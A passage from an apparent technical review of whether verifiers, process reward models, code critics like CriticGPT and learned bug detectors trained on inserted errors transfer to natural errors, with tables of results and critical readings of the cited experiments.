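Kim and colleagues also train a second model to predict the labels that the search finds, so that it can label reasoning without knowing the answer. Their experiments on logic puzzles fall into four groups:

| Method | Source of the training chains | Source of the test chains | Result |
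|---|---|---|---|
| Search | No training | Corrupted | 91% of labels correct |
| Search | No training | Natural | 92% of labels correct |
| Trained model | Corrupted | Corrupted | About 96% of labels correct |
| Trained model | Natural | Natural | Final answers improve from 71.2% to 73.0% correct |

None of these trains on corrupted chains and tests on natural ones, so they do not contradict Wu and colleagues. The first two rows suggest that a method trained on neither source can handle both, but this comparison is uncertain because the corruption made about half of the statements wrong. Labelling every step "true" would score about 50% on those chains, but 90% on natural chains if only one step in ten was wrong. Similar scores on the two sets may therefore reflect quite different skill at finding errors.

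The natural test also used labels from GPT-4.1, a stronger model, so its 92% measures agreement with another verifier. Kim and colleagues describe their results on natural errors as preliminary.

### Corrupted logic that helped to choose natural solutions

Chi and Wang come closer to a counterexample. They trained PRMs on 20,000 examples with corrupted logical deductions, then used each PRM to choose between solutions written by the base model it was built on. The errors in those solutions were natural.

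The corruptions fall into 11 types. One treats "either A or B, but not both" as if both could be true. Another applies a rule backwards, concluding A from B when the rule is "if A then B". After each corruption, a program recomputes the later steps from the false conclusion. Chi and Wang gave the correct and corrupted versions the same story, characters and vocabulary when translating the symbols into ordinary language, which removes many of the cues that could distinguish them.

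For each problem, the base model wrote eight solutions. The PRM scored every step, and the solution whose lowest step score was highest became the final answer. Scoring with the trained PRM instead of the untrained model raised average accuracy over seven logic benchmarks from 52.8% to 59.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B. So training on corrupted steps carried over to natural errors to some extent.

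This test is easier than the one Wu and colleagues used, because a PRM only has to rank a correct solution first among eight, which it can do without catching most of the wrong ones. A majority vote among the eight answers, without a verifier, reached 57.4% for Llama and 54.0% for Qwen. The vote beat the Llama PRM on four of the seven benchmarks.

At least one of the Llama figures must also be wrong, or come from a different set of solutions. On a benchmark of puzzles about time, the majority vote was right on 72.0% of the problems, but reportedly only 60.4% had any correct solution among the eight, and the vote can only pick an answer that appears in one of those solutions. The PRM's largest gain was on this benchmark, and without it the average gain for Llama falls from 6.3 to 4.8 points.

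Chi and Wang compared their PRMs, which were trained on corrupted logic, with PRMs trained on different process data. The best of the other PRMs averaged 57.5% for Llama and 61.0% for Qwen, slightly below Chi and Wang's. But the other PRMs specialised in mathematics, and the test was in logic. A PRM trained on natural errors in logic might have done better than either group.

A second test used ProcessBench, a set of model-written mathematical solutions in which people marked the first error. The Llama PRM's F1 score, which combines success on flawed solutions with success on correct ones, rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. Both the subject and the source of errors differed from those in training, so the low final score does not show that training on corrupted steps was the cause. The gain is also hard to attribute to better error detection alone,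 because a model that starts at 4.1 out of 100 may mostly need to learn what the task is.

The definition of an error may also hinder transfer. About 6% of the training examples contain a "redundant step", which correctly repeats something the solution has already established. The PRM learns to reject such steps, but a person marking a mathematics solution would probably accept them. The λ term in the earlier bound covers this kind of mismatch.

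*Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) takes a different approach to choosing which errors to plant. Its system first uses a symbolic checker to remove calculation and syntax errors and leaves the rest to the PRM, so the planted training errors must also pass the checker. For example, the system replaces the final velocity in a physics calculation with the initial velocity, which has the same units, and redoes the arithmetic so that only the choice of quantity is wrong. The researchers used the language model GPT-5.2 to keep such substitutions plausible. This approach brings the planted errors closer to those the PRM will meet in use, although they may still differ from the mistakes of the model whose work it checks.

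### From a model's own errors to inserted ones

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested transfer in the opposite direction. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to judge their own solutions to mathematics problems. At each stage of training, the current model wrote eight solutions to each problem. These were labelled using an answer key, and the model earned a reward for correctly judging a solution right or wrong. Half of the solutions in each batch were correct, so the models couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict.

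Chen and colleagues tested whether this helped with inserted errors. They took reasoning the 7-billion-parameter model had written for 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 rewrite the opening steps and insert mistakes, and then asked the trained models to finish the solutions. The model trained to judge its own work reached the correct answer significantly more often than either the untrained model or one trained only to solve problems. Training only to solve problems gave little improvement over no training.

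A model could reach the right answer without detecting the error, by ignoring the faulty opening and starting again. But better problem-solving probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. The models trained to judge and the models trained to solve had similar average accuracy on six ordinary mathematics benchmarks (38.4% and 38.9% at the largest size). If judging practice had only made a model better at mathematics, training to solve problems should have helped about as much with the faulty openings.

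The same training carried over to natural errors from another model. Chen and colleagues asked each version to judge solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Size of Qwen2.5 model | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to judge its own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

These figures are shares of correct verdicts, so they don't separate recall from false alarms. Training the largest model to judge solutions beat training it to solve problems by less than one point, which suggests that much of its gain could have come from getting better at mathematics.

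Together with the results from Wu and colleagues, this might suggest that skill transfers more easily from natural errors to inserted ones than the other way round, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish that. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, mostly larger models, and a test that gave credit for recovery at any point in the solution. They also didn't train a model on inserted mistakes, so this comparison is also missing a condition.

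Chen and colleagues' training data also left out some of the hardest natural errors. They discarded every problem on which all eight attempts failed, because such problems were usually beyond the model's ability. This removed many of the errors that a model makes on every attempt, which redoing the work would not expose. So the training's success doesn't show that practice on natural errors would have fixed the failures in multiplication.

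### Exact labels without planted errors

In some tasks, natural errors can also be labeled exactly. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, introduce FoVer, a method in which language models solve formal logic problems or write formal proofs and software checks each step, so nobody has to plant errors or find them by hand.

To check a logical step, the software tests whether the premises can all be true while the conclusion is false. If they can't, the conclusion follows. For example, a solution might use "A is true" and "if A then B" to conclude B. B can't be false when both premises are true, so the step is valid. If the solution next uses B and the same rule to conclude C, the software can find a case where both premises are true and C is false, so it marks the step as wrong.

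The training set contains 40,000 steps, half of them wrong, from solutions by Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Kamoi and colleagues trained a PRM on each model and tested both on ProcessBench, where the solutions are in ordinary mathematical language. They measured AUROC, the chance that a PRM scores a random correct step higher than a random wrong one, which would be 50% for guessing. AUROC rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen.

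The untrained Llama's scores already separate right steps from wrong ones 67% of the time, so the model has some ability to find errors. Chi and Wang's untrained Llama-3.1-8B, however, had an F1 of only 4.1 on ProcessBench. The two teams used different prompts and measures, but the contrast supports the suspicion that Chi and Wang's F1 gain came partly from the model learning where to set the threshold between right and wrong steps.

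FoVer also suggests that a verifier may not need to train on its own errors. Qwen wrote 30,000 of the 40,000 training steps and Llama only 10,000, yet both PRMs gained 9.9 points. If training on a model's own errors were much better than training on another model's natural errors, Qwen should have gained more. This is only suggestive, because Llama started from a lower score and had more room to improve.

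Kamoi and colleagues argue that inserting mistakes into solutions produces unnatural training errors. They did not test whether this makes training worse, since they did not train a PRM on corrupted versions of the same formal solutions. That comparison would be unusually fair because the software could label both sets of errors by the same standard.

That standard can also penalize harmless rounding. In one of the test solutions, a model worked out that x was less than 245/45, or 5.444…, and wrote 5.44. The problem asked for a whole number, so the rounding made no difference. The untrained Llama model gave the step a score of 1.00, but the PRM trained with FoVer gave it 0.68. Kamoi and colleagues warn that formal labels may make PRMs too strict about steps like this, which would raise the false alarm rate on ordinary solutions.

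## Code critics trained on human-inserted bugs and tested on naturally occurring ones

In 2024, OpenAI trained a code critic called CriticGPT mainly on bugs that people had inserted by hand. The training improved its reviews of code with natural bugs, but less than its reviews of code with inserted bugs. The critic also learned not to report some kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

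An earlier OpenAI experiment tested the opposite direction, from natural flaws to planted ones. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries by imitating human critiques of model-written summaries. People then looked for flaws in new summaries, either alone or with eight suggestions from the model. When the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw in the summary, people found it 45% of the time with the suggestions and 27% of the time without them.

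The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques valid when people had the suggestions and 73% when they didn't, so the suggestions did not simply lead people to accept more false complaints. However, the test measured what people found with help, not the model's own recall, and Saunders and colleagues did not train a second model on misleading summaries for comparison.

### Bugs chosen to get past a critic

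McAleese and colleagues started with Python code that ChatGPT had written. A contractor added a subtle bug and described it as if they had found it in a code review. The contractor also ran an existing critic on the edited code three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once.

This rule mostly excludes very easy bugs. If the critic catches a bug with probability p on each of three independent attempts, the bug passes with probability 1 − p³. That is 87.5% for a bug the critic catches half the time, 27% for one it catches 90% of the time, and 3% for one it catches 99% of the time. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce the rule strictly, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also updated the critic twice, so many bugs had to get past ChatGPT and many others an early CriticGPT.

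The inserted bugs therefore have an adversarial element. The code around them is also more realistic than the code around many artificial errors, because ChatGPT wrote it and CriticGPT would later review code of the same kind. But the contractor chose the type of bug and where to put it, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted bugs differ considerably from natural model errors. They suggest training a model to insert the bugs instead, which is close to what a sneaky prover does.

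### Learning from ranked critiques

After inserting a bug, the same contractor compared four critiques of the edited code, three written by models and one drawn from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated whether each critique caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, whether it contained nitpicks or made-up bugs, and how good it was overall.

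A reward model then learned to predict the overall rankings, and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The large majority of the training data came from code with inserted bugs, but some came from code that nobody had edited.

McAleese and colleagues also used the reward model to guide a search for longer critiques. A critique consists of passages quoted from the code, each followed by a comment. The search forces the critic to start a new quotation, samples four continuations and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then extends each of those in four new ways and repeats the process for four rounds in total, which produces 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. From these it selects the critique with the highest sum of reward score and a bonus for each quoted passage. A larger bonus leads to longer critiques,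 which catch more bugs but contain more false claims.

"CriticGPT" usually means the trained critic with this search, set to produce about four comments per critique. Some of the most informative results come from the critic without the search, which McAleese and colleagues call "RL only". All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, so the absolute scores are dated, though the comparisons between kinds of training data are less so.

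### Two test sets with different opponents

McAleese and colleagues tested their critics on two sets of code with known bugs:

| | Human Inserted Bugs | Human Detected Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the bug | A contractor's edit | ChatGPT's own mistake |
| How it entered the set | The contractor recorded it | An earlier rater gave the answer a low score and described a clear problem |
| Average severity | Higher | Lower |
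| Difficulty for people | Higher | Lower |
| Likeness to CriticGPT's training data | High | Lower |
| How often raters preferred a model's critique to a person's | Over 80% | 62.8% for CriticGPT |

The fall from over 80% to 62.8% does not by itself measure how much skill critics lose in moving from inserted bugs to natural ones, because both figures compare critics with people, and people did better on the natural, detected bugs. Even a critic that caught the same share of both kinds would win fewer comparisons on the detected set. That set also favours people because a person had already found every bug in it.

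The 62.8% figure is still good evidence that CriticGPT was useful on natural bugs. Its published 69% confidence interval, about one standard error on each side, runs from 60.5% to 65.1%. A 95% interval would run from roughly 58% to 67%, well above an even split. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT's suggestions also beat contractors working alone in 60.4% of comparisons.

Raters preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT at almost the same rate, 62.7%, on the detected bugs. OpenAI's 2024 announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4*, attributes this partly to CriticGPT producing fewer nitpicks and invented problems. A critique can therefore be preferred without catching more bugs, so the preference figures don't measure recall. They also include no critic trained on natural bugs for comparison.

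### What the critic learned to leave out

In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues examined transfer more directly by comparing how often each critic caught the known bug in the inserted set with how often its critiques of the detected set were comprehensive, meaning that they missed no clear and serious problem. The RL-only critic improved on ChatGPT more on the first measure than on the second. According to McAleese and colleagues, it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs.

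This is a direct downside of the mismatch between training and test sources, although the two measures also assess different things. A critique that mentions the one known bug passes the inserted-bug test even if it misses another problem, but it would not count as comprehensive.

One possible cause is that the critic learned during training when a comment was worth making. Suppose a correct comment adds 3 points to a critique's score and a mistaken one subtracts 1. A comment is then worth making if it has more than a 25% chance of being correct. Suppose also that a warning about one type of error would be correct 10% of the time in the training set but 40% of the time in natural code. The critic would learn not to give the warning, even though it would be worth giving on natural code, and might still be able to recognise the error.

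The search results fit this explanation. When the search forced the critic to write more comments, its critiques caught more of the inserted bugs and became more comprehensive on the detected ones. But the extra comments could have covered types of error that the critic already reported often, so these results do not show that it started reporting the omitted types again.

A critic's recall can change a great deal without further training. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, added one sentence to a model reviewer's instructions, telling it to find what the visible tests did not cover. The number of faulty programs it flagged rose from 10 to 25 out of 56. The share of correct programs it flagged also rose by about 12.5 percentage points, although that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. If CriticGPT missed bugs mainly because it was reluctant to comment,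 different instructions or a different reward might have helped it catch some of them with little effort.

The RL-only critic could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on the detected bugs, but it had higher precision and recall on them than another version of ChatGPT, which McAleese and colleagues had trained on a subset of the usual data for about as long as CriticGPT. These results are compatible because the production version of ChatGPT was trained with far more data and compute, so comparing CriticGPT with it mixes the effects of the training data and the amount of training. The RL-only critic was also more cautious, which reduced both false claims and coverage.

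The comparison with the less-trained ChatGPT is fairer, and it suggests that training on inserted bugs does help with natural ones. But ChatGPT was trained on general assistant tasks, not critiques of natural bugs. The result therefore shows that CriticGPT's data was better for training a critic than ordinary ChatGPT data, without establishing whether inserted bugs are better training data than natural ones.

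McAleese and colleagues also estimated, by a simple extrapolation, that a model without the critic training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to miss as few inserted bugs as the RL-only critic. This figure can't be applied to natural bugs, because production ChatGPT was more comprehensive than the RL-only critic on the detected set.

### Why a known bug improves the labels

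McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on comparisons of unedited code, and these critics did much worse on both test sets. This is surprising at first, because unedited code contains the natural errors that a critic will meet in use, so it should be better training data for at least the detected bugs.

OpenAI's researchers suspect that the labels were the problem. A rater who compares critiques of unedited code has to decide whether each complaint is right and whether all the critiques missed something. Many of the answers contain no serious bug, so the rater may end up choosing on style. A rater who knows about a particular bug can simply check which critiques mention it, so OpenAI used the person who had inserted the bug as the rater.

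Data on rater agreement support this. Raters agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code came straight from ChatGPT's low-rated answers, but agreed considerably more when the code had an inserted bug with a description.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on a later OpenAI code reviewer, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. She had sometimes dismissed a comment on her own code, then found after an hour's work that it was right.

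A reward model needs far more data to learn the same thing from noisy labels, although averaging over many comparisons cancels some of the noise. Suppose that a rater who knows of a specific bug in the code picks the better critique 90% of the time, and a rater who doesn't picks it 60% of the time. It would take a majority vote of about 40 independent raters without that knowledge to match one rater who has it.

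The experiment leaves open whether the benefit came from inserting bugs or from knowing about them. McAleese and colleagues changed both at once:

| Code used in training | Raters had a description of a bug | Raters had no description |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs | CriticGPT's main training data | Not tested |
| Unedited code | Not tested | Critics that did much worse on both test sets |

Natural bugs with good descriptions would fill one of the gaps. The Human Detected Bugs set consisted of such bugs, since the original raters had explained the problems they found. A larger set might have given labels as reliable as those for inserted bugs and a more realistic mix of errors. But it would have contained only errors that people had noticed, so a critic trained on it might have learned little about subtler ones. Contractors who insert bugs can try to make them subtle and still know where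 they are.

The evidence against unedited code is also weaker than the rest of the CriticGPT results. McAleese and colleagues had GPT-4 grade these critics in place of human evaluators. A grader from the same model family as the critics may miss some of the same bugs. They also limit the finding to their own compute budget, and a larger one might have overcome some of the noise.

Running the code is another way to get reliable labels for natural bugs. *ExecuCritic* (2026) ties its critic's reward to test results, so nobody has to insert bugs or judge critiques manually. But this requires runnable tests for every training problem. McAleese and colleagues wanted a method that would also work for open-ended tasks, which have no such tests.

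### Checking whether the edits were recognisable

Knowing where the bug is would be of little use if the contractor's edits were easy to spot. If the edits were in a different coding style, for example, a critic could learn to flag any line that did not look like ChatGPT's work.

To check whether inserting a bug left an obvious sign, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Half of the test examples contained an inserted bug. Small models struggled with the task, and performance improved smoothly as the models grew. Even a very small model could distinguish Kirchner and colleagues' two provers, so the small models' difficulty here makes an obvious sign seem unlikely.

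The success of the larger classifiers is harder to interpret because they may have detected either the bugs or subtle signs of editing that the smaller models could not detect. They had also trained on good and bad code from many other sources, which could have taught them to judge code more generally.

CriticGPT probably did not depend on whatever signs the classifiers used. McAleese and colleagues found that critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time in the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Across the whole set, a classifier's score poorly predicted whether a critic would succeed.

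### Natural errors that people had missed

Both main test sets leave out natural errors that no person noticed. McAleese and colleagues looked for such errors by running the RL-only critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had already rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers that the first had called flawless.

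The critic evidently found many real problems that a person had missed, even though most of these answers were not about code. But the rise from 6% to 24% does not measure its recall, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and contractors did not review the others in the same way. Seeing a critique may also have persuaded some contractors that a minor or imaginary problem was serious. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading a critic's hallucinations. In the remaining 76%, the critique did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

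McAleese and colleagues got a much less encouraging result on competition programming. They had ChatGPT attempt hard problems many times, and paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was correct without running the code, and giving them a critique of each solution did not help significantly.

These failed solutions contained natural errors found by tests rather than by a person, so they may include the kind of subtle mistake that is missing from the detected set. McAleese and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the solutions took a great deal of sampling to produce while each critique took only one attempt. They used an early critic without the search and did not try giving it much more compute. The problems may have been too hard for any critic of that size, whatever its training data.

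Tests are not always a fair target for a critic either. Dong studied 110 short programs that passed the tests shown to the model that wrote them but failed a hidden set. The main reviewer flagged 10.7% of them on one reading and 30.0% over eight readings, but it also flagged 16.0% of correct programs over eight readings. Reviewers from three model groups never flagged 57 of the faulty programs. Two models later judged that for 44 of these, the written specification did not settle what the hidden tests required. No person checked these judgements, but they suggest that some of the apparent misses came from vague specifications. Planted bugs can avoid this problem, because a contractor can choose one that clearly breaks the instructions.

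### Later tests on both kinds of bug

Researchers have since tested newer models on both artificial and natural bugs, but mostly without training a critic on either. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) report the largest difference between the two in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. They asked five language models to review 100 small code changes with bugs inserted by rule and 50 real pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that fixed bugs. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.847 on the inserted bugs and 0.066 on the real pull requests.

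Most of this gap probably comes from the size of the changes rather than from whether the bugs were natural. Kumar and colleagues call size the dominant predictor. However, the longest artificial change had 40 lines, and all but two of the real changes had at least 50, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of source.

The labels were also unreliable. A program labeled code as buggy if a real pull request had removed or changed it, but pull requests often include reformatting and other unrelated edits. A reviewer could therefore find the actual bug and still appear to have missed most of the problems. Showing reviewers a bug fix as it was merged is also a problem, because they are then looking for a bug in the change that removed it.

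Kumar and colleagues ran the same model on another benchmark of 50 real pull requests, where people had selected the comments a good reviewer should make, and it had an F1 score of 0.364. The projects and grading differed, so the two scores are not exactly comparable, but the result suggests that real code alone does not explain a score as low as 0.066.

Mahmud compared natural bugs and mutants in the same hardware designs, which avoids the problem of size. Ten of the 12 reviewers missed more of the natural bugs than of the mutants. Mahmud suggests that a mutant stands out because it changes a single visible operator or comparison, while a bug in model-written code is part of code that the model generated to look right.

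In CriticGPT's two test sets, the inserted bugs were harder than the natural ones. Besides how the natural bugs were selected, one likely reason is that the contractors could test their bugs against a critic, whereas a mutation rule makes the same change whether or not anyone will notice it. Knowing that a bug was inserted is therefore not enough to predict how difficult it will be, and probably not enough to predict how well a critic trained on such bugs will transfer.

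*Tricky²* could support a closer comparison because it adds a model-inserted bug to programs that already contain a person's natural mistake, so a critic could be tested on both kinds in the same code. However, its natural mistakes all come from people rather than models.

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained verifiers on natural model errors. Each of the 50,000 training examples gave the verifier two to five solutions to a programming problem, and it had to choose the only one that passed every test. They evaluated the verifiers on solutions by stronger models, on wrong solutions that passed 70% to 90% of the tests, and on code altered to exploit known biases of model judges. None of these evaluations used newly inserted bugs. The alterations made wrong solutions look better and correct ones look worse, but the mistakes themselves were natural.

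In their experiments, on-policy training mattered most for small verifiers. "On-policy" here refers to the verdicts that the verifier writes during training. The code came from the same 50,000 examples throughout, so this result is not evidence for training on a model's own errors.

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code without access to the surrounding project, and the study did not cover bugs spread over many lines. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an article on the same later reviewer as the talk, judge that CriticGPT was unsuitable for practical deployment.

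## Bug detectors and repair agents on real software

A detector that scans a real codebase must find a few bugs among thousands of correct functions. Early learned detectors were trained on inserted bugs and scored above 90% accuracy on test sets made the same way, but had less than 10% precision on real repositories. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) attributed this drop to real bugs being different from inserted ones and much rarer.

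### Real bugs lowered recall and rare bugs lowered precision

He et al. studied three types of bug in Python code. A variable misuse puts the wrong variable in an expression, such as width × width where the programmer meant width × height. A wrong binary operator might be "less than" in place of "less than or equal to". An argument swap passes two values to a function in the wrong order.

In their first experiment, they trained a detector of variable misuses on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with randomly inserted bugs. The detector was built on CuBERT, a language model trained on source code. They then changed the test set in two stages:

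| Test set | Result |
|---|---|
| Inserted bugs, balanced with correct functions | Close to perfect |
| Real bugs, balanced with correct functions | Precision fell by 7%, recall by 56% |
| Real bugs among far more correct functions | Precision of 3% |

The change of source mainly reduced recall. Precision fell sharply only when the researchers added correct code, which cannot affect recall. The fall in precision from over 90% to under 10% therefore comes mostly from a low base rate, and a detector trained on perfectly realistic bugs could have shown much of the same fall. In the main test set, about one function in 180 contained a variable misuse, and a detector trained only on inserted bugs flagged about 5% of the correct functions. Even if it had caught every bug, its precision would have been about 9%.

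The loss of recall is more surprising, because the real and inserted bugs were the same kinds of edit. He and colleagues found the real ones by searching project histories for changes that fit a fixed set of rules, such as replacing one variable with another. The two sets differed mainly in where the bugs occurred and which variables they involved. The program that inserted bugs chose both at random, while programmers presumably confuse particular variables in particular places. As in Wu and colleagues' multiplication experiment, producing the right kinds of error was not enough for the skill to transfer.

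### Training on inserted bugs first and real ones second

Real bugs of these types are scarce. For variable misuse, He and colleagues had 626 to train on, compared with about 147,000 inserted ones. They therefore trained the detector in two phases, first on the inserted bugs and an equal number of correct functions, then on the 626 real bugs and 118,888 correct functions. The second mix roughly matched the ratio of buggy to correct functions in the repositories they came from. They tested the detector on other repositories.

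They also trained detectors with parts of this procedure removed or changed. Their precision and recall figures imply the following counts:

| Training | Variable misuses found (of 336) | False alarms (of 61,539) | Wrong operators found (of 491) | False alarms (of 41,303) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs only | 119 | about 3,350 | 241 | about 2,250 |
| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 | 127 | 139 |
| Both in a single phase | 81 | about 1,350 | 204 | about 1,370 |
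| Inserted bugs, then rare inserted bugs | 21 | 38 | 29 | 79 |
| Inserted bugs, then rare real bugs | 46 | 25 | 216 | 197 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of using real bugs, because both detectors had the same first training phase and equally rare bugs in the second. For variable misuse, the detector trained on real bugs found more than twice as many bugs and raised fewer false alarms, so a different threshold cannot explain its advantage. For wrong operators, it found seven times as many but also raised more false alarms, so a different threshold might explain part of the gain.

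This experiment includes the control missing from the experiments on corrupted steps and on CriticGPT, a detector trained on the target source. It shows that a detector can learn something from a few hundred natural bugs that it does not learn from many more inserted ones. But the inserted bugs were still useful. Without them, the variable-misuse detector labelled every function as correct, and the wrong-operator detector found 127 bugs instead of 216.

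Adding a second training phase in which inserted bugs were rare cut false alarms on variable misuse from about 3,350 to 38, but the number of bugs found also fell, from 119 to 21. The detector may simply have become more reluctant to flag anything. To examine this, He and colleagues kept the real bugs in the second phase fixed and varied the number of correct functions. As the mix went from one correct function per bug to the full imbalance, average precision, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, rose from 7.4 to 21.0 for variable misuse and from 19.8 to 39.9 for wrong operators. Making bugs rarer therefore did more than shift the detector's threshold, but each increase also gave the detector new correct functions to learn from, which may explain part of the gain.

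Mixing all the training data into one phase worked poorly. He and colleagues attribute this to the inserted bugs outnumbering the real ones, which made up 0.4% of the variable misuses in the mixture. About 36% of the functions in the mixture were also buggy, far more than in real code, so this comparison does not show which problem mattered more.

The choice of inserted bugs may still matter when a detector is later trained on real ones. He and colleagues also trained a different kind of detector, a graph neural network, on bugs from BugLab, a system that learns which bugs to insert while it trains a detector. After further training on real bugs, this version found 32% of the wrong operators, compared with 12% for a version first trained on random bugs, and its precision was also higher. However, both versions found almost no variable misuse bugs.

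Even the full method with CuBERT, which closed the gap in precision, caught only 14% of the real variable misuses, leaving a gap in recall.

### Developers' fixes as a definition of a bug

He and colleagues then ran their detectors on the latest versions of repositories they had not used in training, and inspected 100 warnings for each type of bug:

| Type of warning | Bugs | Code quality issues | False alarms |
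|---|---|---|---|
| Variable misuse | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong operator | 6 | 80 | 14 |
| Wrong operator, after filtering | 37 | 11 | 52 |
| Argument swap | 17 | 3 | 80 |

Most of the wrong-operator warnings were about code that usually works but breaks a Python convention, such as comparing a value to None with "==" instead of "is". The detector had learned to flag such code because developers had corrected similar lines in the training repositories, and the search of project histories had labelled those lines as bugs. When the researchers filtered out these warnings, the share of actual bugs rose from 6% to 37%.

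Labels based on developers' corrections set a looser standard than requiring that the program behave incorrectly, because a correction shows only that someone wanted to change the code.

### Mutants as substitutes for real faults in software testing

Software engineers have also long used mutants to judge how good a set of tests is. They make many mutants of a program and count how many cause at least one test to fail. The count is useful only if test suites that catch more mutants also catch more real faults.

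Andrews (2005) concluded from the data then available that mutants are similar to real faults, while faults inserted by hand seem harder to detect than real ones. People also found inserted faults harder to detect than real ones in CriticGPT's test sets. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, compared mutants with 357 real faults in five open-source Java programs. Test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults. A suite that runs more of a program's code will probably catch more of both, so they controlled for code coverage, and the correlation remained.

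That result covers whole test suites, and mutants can be less reliable for other comparisons. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (Luo, Moran and colleagues, 2018) used the same 357 faults to compare eight ways of ordering tests so that failures appear sooner. The methods appeared to perform about 20% better on average on mutants than on real faults, but about 3% worse after the researchers removed trivial and redundant mutants. For some programs, the methods also ranked differently on mutants and on real faults, so the best method on mutants might not be the best on real faults.

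Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) asked the same question about neural networks in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*. A fault here is a mistake in training the network, such as using the wrong loss function or mislabelled data. They compared 86 real faults with mutants made by changing the data or the training program before training the network, and with mutants made by altering a trained network, for example by shuffling its weights.

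Ahmed and colleagues measured the likeness between a mutant and a real fault in two ways. Suppose ten test inputs expose a mutant, 26 expose a real fault, and six expose both. The coupling strength is 6/10, or 0.6, because six of the ten inputs that expose the mutant also expose the fault. The overlap is only 6/30, or 0.2, because 30 inputs expose at least one of them. Mutants made before training are the more realistic kind. For most of the rules that produce them, the median coupling strength was above 0.5, with a maximum of about 0.6, and the median overlap was between about 0.15 and 0.25. An input that exposes one of these mutants is therefore fairly likely to expose the real fault, but the mutant and the fault fail on largely different inputs.

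All of these studies concern test suites, which check a program's behavior by running it. A test suite does not learn from mutants, and its results do not depend on how the code was edited except through the program's behavior. A learned verifier that reads code can pick up signs of the editing that no test would detect. Similarity in code and similarity in behavior do not always go together. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing* reports that artificial faults can resemble real ones in the code without behaving like them. The correlation that Just and colleagues found is therefore compatible with the loss of recall in learned detectors, and it gives little reason to expect that training a verifier on mutants will prepare it for natural bugs.

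### Repair agents trained on unintentional bugs

Agents that repair software also need bugs to train on. The bugs in SWE-smith, a large synthetic collection, come from rules that alter code, a model that rewrites single functions, and a model that undoes past changes to a project. *BugPilot* compares two kinds of bugs from an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, those it introduced unintentionally while adding features and subtle ones it was instructed to introduce.

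The unintentional bugs were harder to repair. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41% of them, compared with 55% of the deliberate ones and 66% of SWE-smith's. The changes that caused them were also larger, affecting 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 for the deliberate bugs.

To compare the bugs as training data, the researchers first trained the open model Qwen3-32B on 5,621 successful repairs. These came from SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, a collection made by undoing real changes to software projects. They then continued training on about 1,200 further repairs from a single source, and tested each resulting model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues:

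| Source of the additional repairs | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Deliberate bugs | 49.9% |
| SWE-smith | 50.5% |
| R2E-Gym | 50.7% |
| Unintentional bugs | 51.9% |

*BugPilot* presents this as a 2% improvement with half the training data. The comparison behind "half" varies within the paper. The abstract gives 1,200 bugs against 3,000, the introduction gives 1,200 repairs against 2,300, and the description of the method gives about the same number for each source. The improvement is modest, since two points are about ten of the 500 issues, and the lead over SWE-smith is about seven issues. With a smaller 14-billion-parameter model, the same additional training on unintentional bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%, although reinforcement learning on those bugs raised it to 42.2%.

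The advantage may also have little to do with whether the bugs were intentional. The unintentional bugs were harder and involved larger changes, and either property could make them better training data. Comparing them with deliberate bugs of the same size and difficulty would help settle this.

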